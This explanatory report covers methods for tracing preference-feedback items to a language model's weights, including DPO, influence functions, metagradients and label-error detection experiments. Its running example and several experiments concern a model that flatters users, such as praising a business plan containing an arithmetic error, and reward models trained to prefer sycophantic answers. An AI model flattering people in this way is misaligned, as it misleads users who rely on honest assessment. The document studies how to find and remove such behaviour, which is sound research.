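# Tracing individual human feedback items to a language model's weights: methods, evidence and limits

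## How feedback becomes weights, and what it would mean to trace it

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests (post-training). Much of post-training uses recorded judgements about which of two answers is better. Tracing one of these judgements means working out which weights it changed, what those weights now do when the model processes a text, and whether a particular answer would have been different without that judgement.

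A feedback item is one recorded judgement. It usually contains a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better one. The two answers, one chosen and one rejected, form a preference pair.

Suppose a user sends a model a poem and asks whether it is ready for a magazine. One answer calls the poem luminous, and the other points out that the metre breaks in the second stanza. A labeller who likes warmth picks the first. A year later, the finished model tells someone else that a business plan with an arithmetic error is superb. Did the labeller's choice about the poem contribute to that answer?

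Several people might want to trace the flattery to its source. Whoever manages the data would like to find the label and correct it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start from the worry that feedback favouring supportive, enthusiastic answers may end up rewarding plain agreement. They also hope a trace could show labellers where their habits differ from an expert's. An engineer who has already noticed the flattery wants to know which items to drop or relabel, preferably without making the model rude. An auditor has a harder job, because safety tests mostly look for failures that somebody has thought of. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, argue that some behaviours appear only under conditions the testers never try, which is a reason to search the training data as well as the model's answers.

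### What a labeller's choice contains

Very little of the labeller's opinion reaches the model. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), labellers often mark a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers then usually reduce the mark to a binary label. If both answers are wrong, the label records only which was less bad. It also omits the reason for the choice. Our labeller may have liked the praise, the length, the opening words or the absence of bullet points, and the item would look the same. Lambert lists flattery, length, formatting and the first few words of an answer among the known sources of bias in such data.

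It is also not obvious what counts as one item. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking was split into every possible pair, so four answers gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. If one of those 36 pairs is removed, the other 35 still reflect most of the labeller's opinion about that prompt.

Often the feedback doesn't come from a person. Xiao and Aranguri describe the preference data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It consists of 378,341 pairs of answers, drawn from a pool of 20 language models and graded by GPT-4o. The top-graded answer was marked as chosen, and a random pick from the rest was marked as rejected. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.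 Outside researchers therefore work largely with public collections or with labels from other models. The mathematics of tracing is the same for human and model labels, but when a model did the grading, the trace ends at that model and its rubric, and there is no human labeller to question.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The weights are stored in large tables of numbers (matrices). They are the same for every user and stay fixed while the model is in use. When a text comes in, the model turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, which multiply and combine them using the weights. This produces temporary numbers called activations, which are new for each text.

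Most current work follows the description of this computation in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer takes this total as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. It may be a few hundred numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Information added by one layer stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

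After the last layer, a matrix converts the final residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that one can split the final scores into a direct contribution from each component, because each component adds its output to the residual stream. These direct contributions understate the effect of components in early layers, which also change the input to all later ones.

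Researchers interpret activations by looking for features, which are directions in the space of activations that they associate with a meaning, such as flattery. They do this because individual numbers in the residual stream seldom have a recognisable meaning. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers assign the meanings themselves, usually after looking at the texts on which a feature is most active.

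### How one item moves the weights

Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training data and low when it does well. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. An update moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers normally average the gradients over a batch of items, update the weights once, and go on to the next batch, often for thousands of updates.

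There are two main routes from a preference pair to the language model. The older one goes through a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra part that outputs a single score for an answer. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

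Here r is the reward model's score. Only the gap between the two scores counts, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The Bradley–Terry loss for one item is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model starts by giving both answers about the poem the same score, the probability of the labeller's choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If "luminous" is already two points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it is two points behind, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The item pushes on the gap with a strength of one minus the probability, so it pushes about seven times harder when "luminous" is two points behind than when it is two points ahead. The effect of one judgement therefore depends on the items that came before it, because they shaped the gap.

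Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning begins. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts (each answer is a rollout), the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training). On this route, the poem item affects the language model only by changing the reward model, which then scores thousands of answers the labeller never saw, so any trace has to go through both networks.

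*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, with a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. DPO divides each answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the frozen copy. The logarithm of that ratio, times a constant, replaces the reward model's score, and the loss is again Bradley–Terry. Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, more strongly when the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

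DPO shortens the trace because the item acts directly on the weights that will later produce the answers. The reason for the preference is still missing. The update favours the whole text of the "luminous" answer, including its praise, punctuation and length, over the whole text of its rival. What the model learns from this, and whether it carries over to business plans, depends on the weights it already had and on what the other items have in common with this one.

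Many of the experiments do not adjust all the weights. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, researchers freeze the original matrices and train a small correction to each, made by multiplying two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) holds 131,072. Min and colleagues trained a reward model this way from Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, and each item's gradient had about 42 million entries. LoRA greatly reduces the computation needed for tracing. It also confines the change to the small corrections, so a finding about where in the model preference training has its effect may not hold for a model whose developers trained every weight.

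### Three links and three questions

Three links connect the labeller's feedback to the model's response to the business plan. First, the training process just described uses the feedback item to adjust the weights. Second, the model uses those weights to compute activations, which are internal numbers, from the business plan. Third, those activations lead to the model's decision to use the word "superb".

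These links are difficult to trace for different reasons. The link from item to weights is difficult because all the updates are added into the same numbers. A developer could log the poem item's share of every update and still not know what the item did, because it also changed the later updates by shifting the weights their gradients depended on. In the link from weights to activations, anyone who has the weights can inspect every number, but it is hard to say what any of them means. The link from activations to decision also involves chance. The model produces probabilities and the program samples from them, so the same activations can lead to "superb" on one occasion and "promising" on another, and a long answer involves hundreds of such draws. It therefore usually makes more sense to explain why an answer was likely than why it appeared.

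People also ask three separate questions about this chain, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

- Which items mattered? An answer is a list of training items, perhaps with scores. Methods that produce such scores go by the name of training-data attribution.
- Where in the model does the change sit? An answer names layers, weights or features: say, a direction in the middle layers that is more active after preference training and goes along with praise.
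- Why did the model give this answer? An answer explains one decision on one prompt, including what in the prompt set it off and what else in the model pulled the other way.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between attributing an output to parts of the input, to training data and to components of the model. They observe that separate research communities developed around the three, although their techniques are similar. Evidence for one kind of attribution does not establish another. An experiment could show that 500 flattering items make a model more flattering without showing which layers changed. Suppressing a flattery direction in the model could produce blunter answers, but that would not establish that the direction came from feedback, since pretraining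 text contains plenty of flattery. Even both results together would not show that flattery explains the model's answer about this business plan, because the model may have missed the arithmetic error.

### Influence as a comparison

What would it mean for the poem item to have caused anything? The usual definition compares two models: the real one, and the one that would have existed without the item. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write the influence of an item as the expected difference between them:

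influence = E[B(model without the item) − B(actual model)]

B is the behaviour being measured, for instance the probability of praising the flawed plan. If removing the item lowers that probability, the influence is negative and the item was supporting the behaviour. E is an average over the randomness in training, which is necessary because two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. If the actual model praises the plan in 31 of 100 samples and the comparison model in 30, we would need to repeat both runs before attributing the difference to the poem item.

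Li and colleagues stress that the definition is incomplete until it specifies the behaviour, the change to the item and how to obtain the comparison model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) allows for either removing an example or altering it, and both are possible with preference data. Removing the poem item represents the case where the labeller never saw the pair, while swapping its label represents the case where the labeller chose the criticism. Swapping is normally the larger change, since it replaces a push towards flattery with a push away from it.

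In leave-out retraining, researchers get the comparison model directly by removing chosen items and training again, then see what changes. For preference data, they usually restart from the checkpoint just before the preference stage to avoid repeating pretraining. This is the standard test because it applies the definition directly. It assumes nothing about the shape of the loss or where in the model the effect might sit, and Zhang and colleagues point out that many later attribution methods are approximations of it that need less compute. It also measures the effect of items on behaviour without examining the model's internals, so researchers can use a clean result to answer the question about items but not the other two.

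Retraining without each item in turn has two drawbacks. The first is the amount of computing it takes. Testing every pair in the OLMo 2 data singly would require 378,341 training runs, or about 43 years if each took an hour and they ran one after another. *Under the Influence* (2026) calls one retraining per item infeasible at the scale of language models. The second is that single-item tests can miss effects that items produce together, however much computing is available. If forty labellers each rewarded flattery in much the same way, removing any one of their items may leave the model about equally flattering. Forty separate tests could then each show almost no influence, even though the forty items together produced the habit. Researchers can leave out whole sets of items to catch this, but they need some idea of which items belong together, because the number of possible sets doubles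 with every item in the data. So they mostly use a method that needs less computing to choose which items to test, and save retraining for checking those. The best-known such method is influence functions, which estimate the effect of a small change in one item's weight in the training loss without training again.

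## What the mathematics of influence can and cannot say

Attribution starts from the gradient of a single item. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues derive it exactly:

gradient of the item's loss = −β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and ∇ takes the gradient with respect to every trained weight. DPO's stand-in for a reward score is r̂, which contains the constant β. The σ term is one number between 0 and 1. At the first update, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both scores are zero and σ is 0.5 for every item. Everything specific to the poem item is then in the square brackets, which hold two lists, each with one number per trained weight.

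A developer who logs training can compute a feedback item's exact gradient at the moment of the update. Hardly any of its entries will be zero, because computing the two answers the labeller compared used almost every trained weight. The update therefore changes nearly all the weights slightly rather than storing the labeller's choice in one place, and the same is true of every other item.

### What one update does to other answers

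The poem item matters to the business plan only if learning from the poem changes the probabilities on the plan. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this effect into three factors:

change in log-probabilities on the plan ≈ −η · A(plan) · K(plan, poem) · G(poem)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. G is the gap between the model's prediction on the poem item and the training target. K measures how much the gradients for the two texts overlap. A accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, so raising one lowers others. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of η, so the approximation is good for a single small step. For text, Ren computes the factors token by token and adds them up. DPO contributes two sets of terms with opposite signs, one for each answer.

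K is the factor that links the labeller's feedback on poems to the model's responses to business plans. The update makes "superb" more likely in a response to a plan if praising a poem and praising a plan involve similar gradients, but it has no first-order effect on that response if the gradients are at right angles. K depends on the weights at the time of the update, although Ren found it fairly stable over training in a small digit-recognition experiment.

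The downward push on the rejected answer has a side effect that Ren calls squeezing. Suppose a model chooses among three whole answers about the poem: a stock reply with probability 0.75, the "luminous" answer with 0.20 and the criticism with 0.05. If training applies only the downward push on the criticism, with a step size of 1, the criticism falls to 0.01, the stock reply rises to 0.86, and the "luminous" answer, which the labeller preferred, drops to 0.13. This happens because the push raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable answer gains most.

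In this toy case, the upward push on the "luminous" answer would more than make up for the drop. In a real model, the two answers diverge after a few words and the two pushes act through shared weights, so the upward push may not make up for it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preferred answers becoming less likely during DPO and attributes this to the rejected answers' gradients, which build up along directions where the loss curves steeply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also take images, attributes the problem to pairs whose rejected answer was already easy to dismiss. Someone tracing the poem item therefore can't assume that it made its chosen answer more likely.

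### What later training does to the update

Suppose the poem item came at step 1,000 of 5,000. Leaving it out would shift the weights slightly, which would change the gradients at all 4,000 later steps. Calculating how the shift changes over those steps requires the Hessian H, a table that describes the curvature of the loss by giving, for each pair of weights, how fast the gradient for one changes as the other moves. Under plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the shift by (I − ηH), where η is the learning rate. The identity matrix I leaves the shift unchanged, and ηH is the correction that the step makes.

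How much of the shift remains depends on the curvature in each direction. After 4,000 steps, about 2% survives where η times the curvature is 0.001, and 96% survives where it is 0.00001. In directions of negative curvature, the shift grows. Data order also matters, because at step 4,900 the same item would have had a different gradient and its shift would have had only 100 steps to fade.

Developers rarely use plain gradient descent. The standard optimizer, AdamW, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses both to set each weight's next step. The poem item's gradient therefore keeps contributing to later updates, and it also rescales the steps that other items cause. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that ignoring these averages was the most damaging mismatch between existing formulas and real training.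 They dropped single examples from single updates, continued training, and compared the true effects with the estimates. For GPT-2, accounting for the averages raised the rank correlation from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the amount of training still to come.

### The influence function

Influence functions skip the path and look only at where training ended. Suppose training reached weights θ that minimise the average loss J, so that the gradient of J there is zero. Now count the poem item slightly more, by an amount ε. The new minimum has to satisfy

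∇J(θ) + ε · ∇L(item) = 0

where L is the item's own loss. As ε moves away from zero, θ has to move too in order to keep the left side at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · (dθ/dε) + ∇L(item) = 0, and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(item)

The change in the weights is minus the inverse Hessian times the item's gradient. Removing one item out of N means setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted change is (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(item). The inverse Hessian makes this change larger in directions where the loss is flat and smaller where it curves sharply. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017.

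This formula gives one number for every weight, and it is as close as the mathematics comes to following a judgement into particular weights. Most tools immediately reduce the list to a single score. They take a behaviour f, such as the log-probability of "superb", and multiply:

influence on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(item)

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, represent the effect of each training item on each weight as a matrix, with a row for each weight and a column for each item. They compute each column's product with ∇f directly, which takes far less computation than writing out the column. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies the same multiplication to a score for one internal component. This reduction is sensible because a reader cannot interpret seven billion tiny changes without knowing their combined effect. But the result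 ranks the items and does not show where in the model they acted.

### Two labellers and one weight

A reward model with a single weight is small enough to check by hand. Let w be the amount by which it scores warm answers above critical ones. Two labellers each compare a warm answer with a critical one, and both prefer the warm one. The loss is

2 · log(1 + e^(−w)) + w²/2

The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss for the two items, and w²/2 is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the loss would keep falling as w grew, so there would be no minimum, which is where the formula starts.

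| Items in the training data | Best w | Probability of preferring the warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.675 | 0.66 |
| One | 0.401 | 0.60 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 |

At w = 0.675, each item has a gradient of −0.337 and the curvature is 1.447. Because the loss is a sum rather than an average, removing an item means ε = −1, and the formula predicts that w will drop by 0.337/1.447 = 0.233. The true drop is 0.274. For removing both items, the formula predicts twice the single-item drop, or 0.466, but w actually falls by 0.675, to zero.

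Part of this is approximation error. The curvature of 1.447 includes contributions from both items, but only one remains after the removal, so the formula underestimates the change. The formula can also overestimate a change. If one labeller had chosen the critical answer instead, the two items would cancel and w would fall by 0.675 to 0, while the formula predicts a drop of 0.691.

Even perfect estimates would not solve the second problem, which is that the effects of removing items one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Retraining without just one of two identical items lowers w by 0.274, but retraining without both lowers it by 0.675, more than twice as much. When one item is removed, the other has a stronger effect on w and makes up some of the loss. Removing the other as well lowers w by a further 0.401, because nothing is left to compensate. Since the items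 are identical, which of them "caused" the larger drop depends only on the order of removal.

With forty identical items, the formula accurately estimates the effect of removing one item but not the effect of all forty together. The best w is then about 2.65, and removing one item lowers it by 0.0193, very close to the 0.0191 the formula predicts. Forty such drops add up to less than 0.8, but the true combined effect is 2.65, so a developer who estimated every single-item effect almost exactly and added them up would still miss more than two-thirds of the labellers' combined effect.

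Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn against adding up individual scores to get the effect of a group. They also point out that removing data, counting it slightly more and replacing it are separate questions, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify conclusions about the others. For preference data, this distinction matters when choosing whether to delete a suspect label or reverse it.

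### Shortcuts for large models

For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. A matrix that large can't be stored, let alone inverted, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller or leaves it out.

EK-FAC keeps more of the curvature's structure than the other common methods. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) explains that EK-FAC first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the curvature that is never negative, and adds a small constant to the diagonal (damping) so that it can be inverted. It then ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this replaces 2.8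 × 10¹⁴ entries with about 34 million. Finally, it uses actual gradients to correct the strength of the curvature along each of the directions these two matrices define.

The other well-known methods save more:

- DataInf, which Yongchan Kwon and colleagues designed for models trained with LoRA, needs the inverse of an average of many matrices and uses the average of their inverses, for which there is a short formula. The two are not equal. With the plain numbers 1 and 3, the inverse of the average is 0.5 and the average of the inverses is 0.67.
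- TracIn drops the curvature. It measures how far the item's gradient and the behaviour's gradient point the same way at several saved checkpoints, and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate.
- TRAK shrinks each gradient by random projection and treats the network as a linear model near its trained weights, as *Traceprop* (2026) summarises. The smaller problem has a manageable Hessian. Users usually average over several trained models.
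- LESS also compares shrunken gradients, but leaves out the inverse Hessian. Its purpose is to choose useful instruction data, which is a looser task than predicting the effect of removing an item.

Storing the gradients is a problem even without the Hessian. At two bytes per weight, one gradient for a seven-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes. Keeping one for each of the 378,341 pairs in the OLMo 2 preference data would take about 5.3 petabytes. Developers could instead recompute the gradients for every new question, but that would require another pass through the data each time.

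Heo and colleagues compress the gradients. They keep the directions in which EK-FAC finds the most curvature, pick out the combinations of these along which the training gradients vary most, and store only a plus or minus sign for each combination, with one scale factor per weight matrix. For a model with 32 billion weights, this cuts a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes, so the gradients for all 378,341 pairs would fit in 44 gigabytes. Each stored sign belongs to a mixture of many weights, so the compression loses most of the information about individual weights. Checking the method against retraining was practical only for GPT-2. For the larger models, they measured agreement with EK-FAC, which is itself an approximation.

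*Under the Influence* tested whether high influence scores point to the right kind of training example. It used small GPT-2-type models, trained once with and once without sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. The comparison confirmed that the model had learned the construction or fact from those sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain it. A search for the source of flattery could also return items that share the query's topic or wording but contain no flattery.

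### What the estimates actually measure

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. Their loss is non-convex, with many minima and flat directions between some of them, and developers often stop training early to save compute or avoid overfitting.

In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and called the estimates fragile. The estimates' accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the penalty on large weights, the method used to invert the Hessian, and the test example. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

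Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the reasons. They split the disagreement with retraining into five parts and measured each on tasks that included image classification and language modelling. Three parts accounted for most of it:

- The formula describes a nudge to the finished model, while retraining starts again from the beginning and may settle in a different minimum.
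- Damping, which makes the Hessian invertible, also holds the estimated weights close to their present values.
- If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even when nobody removes anything.

The other two parts came from the straight-line approximation, which caused the error in the one-weight example, and from inverting the Hessian inexactly. For most of the networks, these two parts were at least ten times smaller.

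Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to another question. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes the version for a group of items, which asks for the weights θ that minimise

average change in outputs + ε · (loss on the chosen items) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

θ₀ is the finished weights. The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data, and the last penalises movement away from θ₀. A negative ε pushes the model to do worse on the chosen items. For the poem item, the question becomes how the finished model would change if it had to unlearn that one judgement while changing its other answers as little as possible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation when it applied EK-FAC to large language models.

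This defence works well for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled items. A data manager doing that needs to know which items the finished model depends on, and the proximal question addresses this. The defence gives weaker support to claims about the training history. If the labeller had never seen the poem, later updates would have started from different weights, so whether the model would have praised the business plan is a question about a different training run. Influence scores can also differ widely from the effect of removing the items. Matlin and colleagues report that removing the 10% of pretraining documents that EK-FAC scored as most responsible for toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%.

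### Differentiating through the training run

The other response was to follow the training path again. Approximate unrolling, which Juhan Bae and others published in 2024, follows an item's effect through training but treats the curvature as constant within each of a few long segments. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops that approximation. It treats the whole training run as a function from item weights to behaviour and differentiates it exactly. The method starts from the gradient of the behaviour at the final model weights, steps backwards through every update with the original batches and optimizer states, and adds up each item's contribution. Researchers call the result a metagradient.

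The usual accuracy test retrains the model without each of many random subsets of the data, then computes the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means chance. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-weight model, on instruction data with LoRA, and removed random sets of 1% of the examples. MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues have since reported 0.995 for a smaller language model.

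Those results come from fine-tuning, and long runs are much harder. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, the metagradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the numbers kept them finite but did not make them accurate.

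| Source | Training covered by the estimate | What the researchers removed | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, LoRA fine-tuning | Random 1% of examples | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | 92-million-weight language model, fine-tuning | Random 1% | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10-million-weight image classifier, full run | Random 1%; random 5% | 0.91; 0.78 |
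| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | One example from one update | 0.28–0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152-million-weight language model, windows of 100 steps | Random subsets | 0.86–0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86-million-weight language model, full run | Random subsets | 0.17–0.22 |

None of these tests used preference pairs. A DPO run looks more like the fine-tuning rows than the last row, because it starts from a trained checkpoint and is short compared with pretraining, so the high figures are encouraging. They still need checking in each case, because when Lee and colleagues lengthened a window on the smaller model to 400 steps, with smaller batches, the correlation fell to −0.08.

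MAGIC also requires smooth training: a small change in an item's weight must not change the gradient abruptly. Many standard training set-ups fail this condition, although Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of initial training often fixed it. MAGIC then needs three to five times as much computing as the training run for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues observe that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of behaviours. Attributing a model's average tendency to flatter over 500 prompts therefore takes one pass, but attributing its answer to each prompt separately takes 500. With 50 passes for 500 prompts, their best method reached a correlation of 0.39.

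These tests all assume a fixed list of training examples, but in reinforcement learning a language model learns from its own rollouts. Removing the poem item therefore also changes which rollouts the model writes and learns from, and the derivative would have to account for this change in sampling too.

### Seeds and symmetries

Even a perfect metagradient applies to only one training run. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights, which developers usually control with a number called a seed. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish between predicting how a particular model would have differed, with those choices held fixed, and predicting the average over new runs. MAGIC makes the first kind of prediction. An auditor studying one deployed model would want the same kind, but would need the developer's record of the batches and the means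 to reproduce every intermediate state.

Lee and colleagues scored the influence of the same blocks of text in training runs with different seeds, batch sizes and optimizers. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, even though each run's scores predicted the effects of retraining well within that run. The kinds of data with the most influence were far more stable across runs. Worked arithmetic examples were repeatedly over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions. If preference training behaves similarly, pairs that reward uncritical praise could be a reproducible cause of flattery, even though the poem item ranks near the top in one run and near the middle in the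 next.

Distributional attribution, which Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed in 2025, accounts for this variation by considering how an item changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. For example, an item might make both very flattering and very blunt models more common while leaving the average amount of flattery unchanged. Comparing averages would miss that change.

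Weight-by-weight answers also depend on how a network's units are ordered. Swapping two units within a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network computing exactly the same function with its weights in different positions. A change at a given position in one model may therefore have no counterpart at that position in another, even if the two models behave identically. Two preference runs from the same checkpoint largely avoid this problem because their units start in the same order.

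LoRA brings the ambiguity back, because many pairs of thin matrices multiply to the same correction, just as 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 6. Switching between these pairs leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian has flat directions and no inverse. Damping resolves this by penalising large changes to the stored numbers. Two analysts could therefore report different weight changes for the same change in behaviour. They can remove this particular ambiguity by comparing the products of the matrices.

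## Experiments that search preference data for the cause of a behaviour

A developer who wants a less flattering model can find the preference items responsible for the flattery without knowing which weights they changed. The developer can rank the items by suspected contribution, then test the top-ranked ones by retraining the model without them or with their labels switched.

How well a search works depends on how the cause is spread over the data. If the cause is concentrated, a minority of items produces most of the behaviour, and those items share something a search can detect. This would be the case if forty labellers rewarded flattery and the other items had nothing to do with it. A diffuse cause consists of weak signals that add up across most of the data, so no short list of items explains the behaviour. If every labeller leaned slightly towards warmth, for example, deleting the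 items from those forty labellers would change the behaviour little.

### Planted label errors

The easiest cause to check is one the researchers planted themselves. Min and colleagues drew two training sets of 15,000 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. In one, they took a fifth of the pairs and marked the longer answer as chosen wherever it wasn't already, which flipped 6.56% of all the labels. In the other, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic answer. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, by flattering or agreeing with them. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated the sycophancy, and their ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as two people's ratings agreed with each other.

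They trained a reward model on each set. Then they used influence functions, in the DataInf approximation with compressed gradients, to estimate how much each training item raised the loss on a separate validation set. The validation set for length held 2,629 pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter, and the one for sycophancy held 171 pairs in which the chosen answer was less sycophantic. A training item that raises the loss on such pairs may have taught the reward model to prefer longer or more sycophantic answers.

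The usual measure of a detector like this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly picked flipped item scores higher than a randomly picked unflipped one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Four simpler scores, based on the reward model's uncertainty about a label or on the distance between an item's activations and those of the validation items, scored 0.53 to 0.62. GPT-4o, which read each pair and picked the more helpful answer, also caught fewer flipped labels than the influence scores did at the same rate of false alarms.

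Flipped labels are rare, so most of the items the method flags are false alarms. At the threshold that catches 80% of the flipped length labels, it also flags about a third of the unflipped ones. Someone cleaning the data would have to check roughly 5,500 items, of which one in seven has a flipped label. For sycophancy, the flagged items make up more than half of the training set, and only one in sixteen has a flipped label.

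Some of the false alarms were probably real errors, since the original labels contain mistakes too. To check, Min and colleagues scored the data with its original labels and gave the 100 most suspicious items to four annotators, including two of the paper's authors. The annotators saw the answers in shuffled order and without the labels.

| Items | Annotators disagreed with the label | Agreed | Tie |
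|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious for length bias | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random items (length data) | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspicious for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random items (sycophancy data) | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The length result is convincing. The sycophancy result is weaker because the annotators also disagreed with a third of the random labels, and some of that disagreement must be a difference of taste.

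They also retrained the reward model after switching the labels of the most suspicious items. In the length experiment, accuracy on the short-answer validation pairs was 49.9% with the planted errors and 58.5% with the original labels. Switching as many labels as they had planted raised it to 59.4%, and switching 1.5 times as many raised it to 64.1%. But they had used the same validation pairs to compute the influence scores, so some improvement on them was to be expected. Accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was chosen fell from 44.9% to 38.1%, below the 41.8% reached with the original labels, because the relabelling was by then teaching the reward model to prefer short answers as well as correcting errors.

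The validation set determines what counts as an error. When the researchers searched for length bias using validation pairs that favoured long answers, the AUC dropped to 0.20, meaning the ranking was nearly reversed. With short-answer pairs from a different dataset, it was 0.62. Fifty well-chosen pairs were enough for most of the accuracy, so little labour is involved. However, whoever runs the search must already suspect the bias and be able to supply examples of better judgement.

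If an expert supplies those examples, the scores might also help to correct a labeller's habits. Min and colleagues tested this with a simulated expert and a simulated non-expert, who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Using the influence scores to adjust the non-expert's weights raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. The adjustment used all 8,218 of the non-expert's items.

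### Pruning and relabelling real data

Without planted errors, researchers have no known errors to check a ranking against, so they have to judge it by using it to change the data and retraining the model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2024), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, did this with a reward model for short summaries, using about 8,500 human-labelled pairs. They removed the 10% of items with the most harmful influence scores and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

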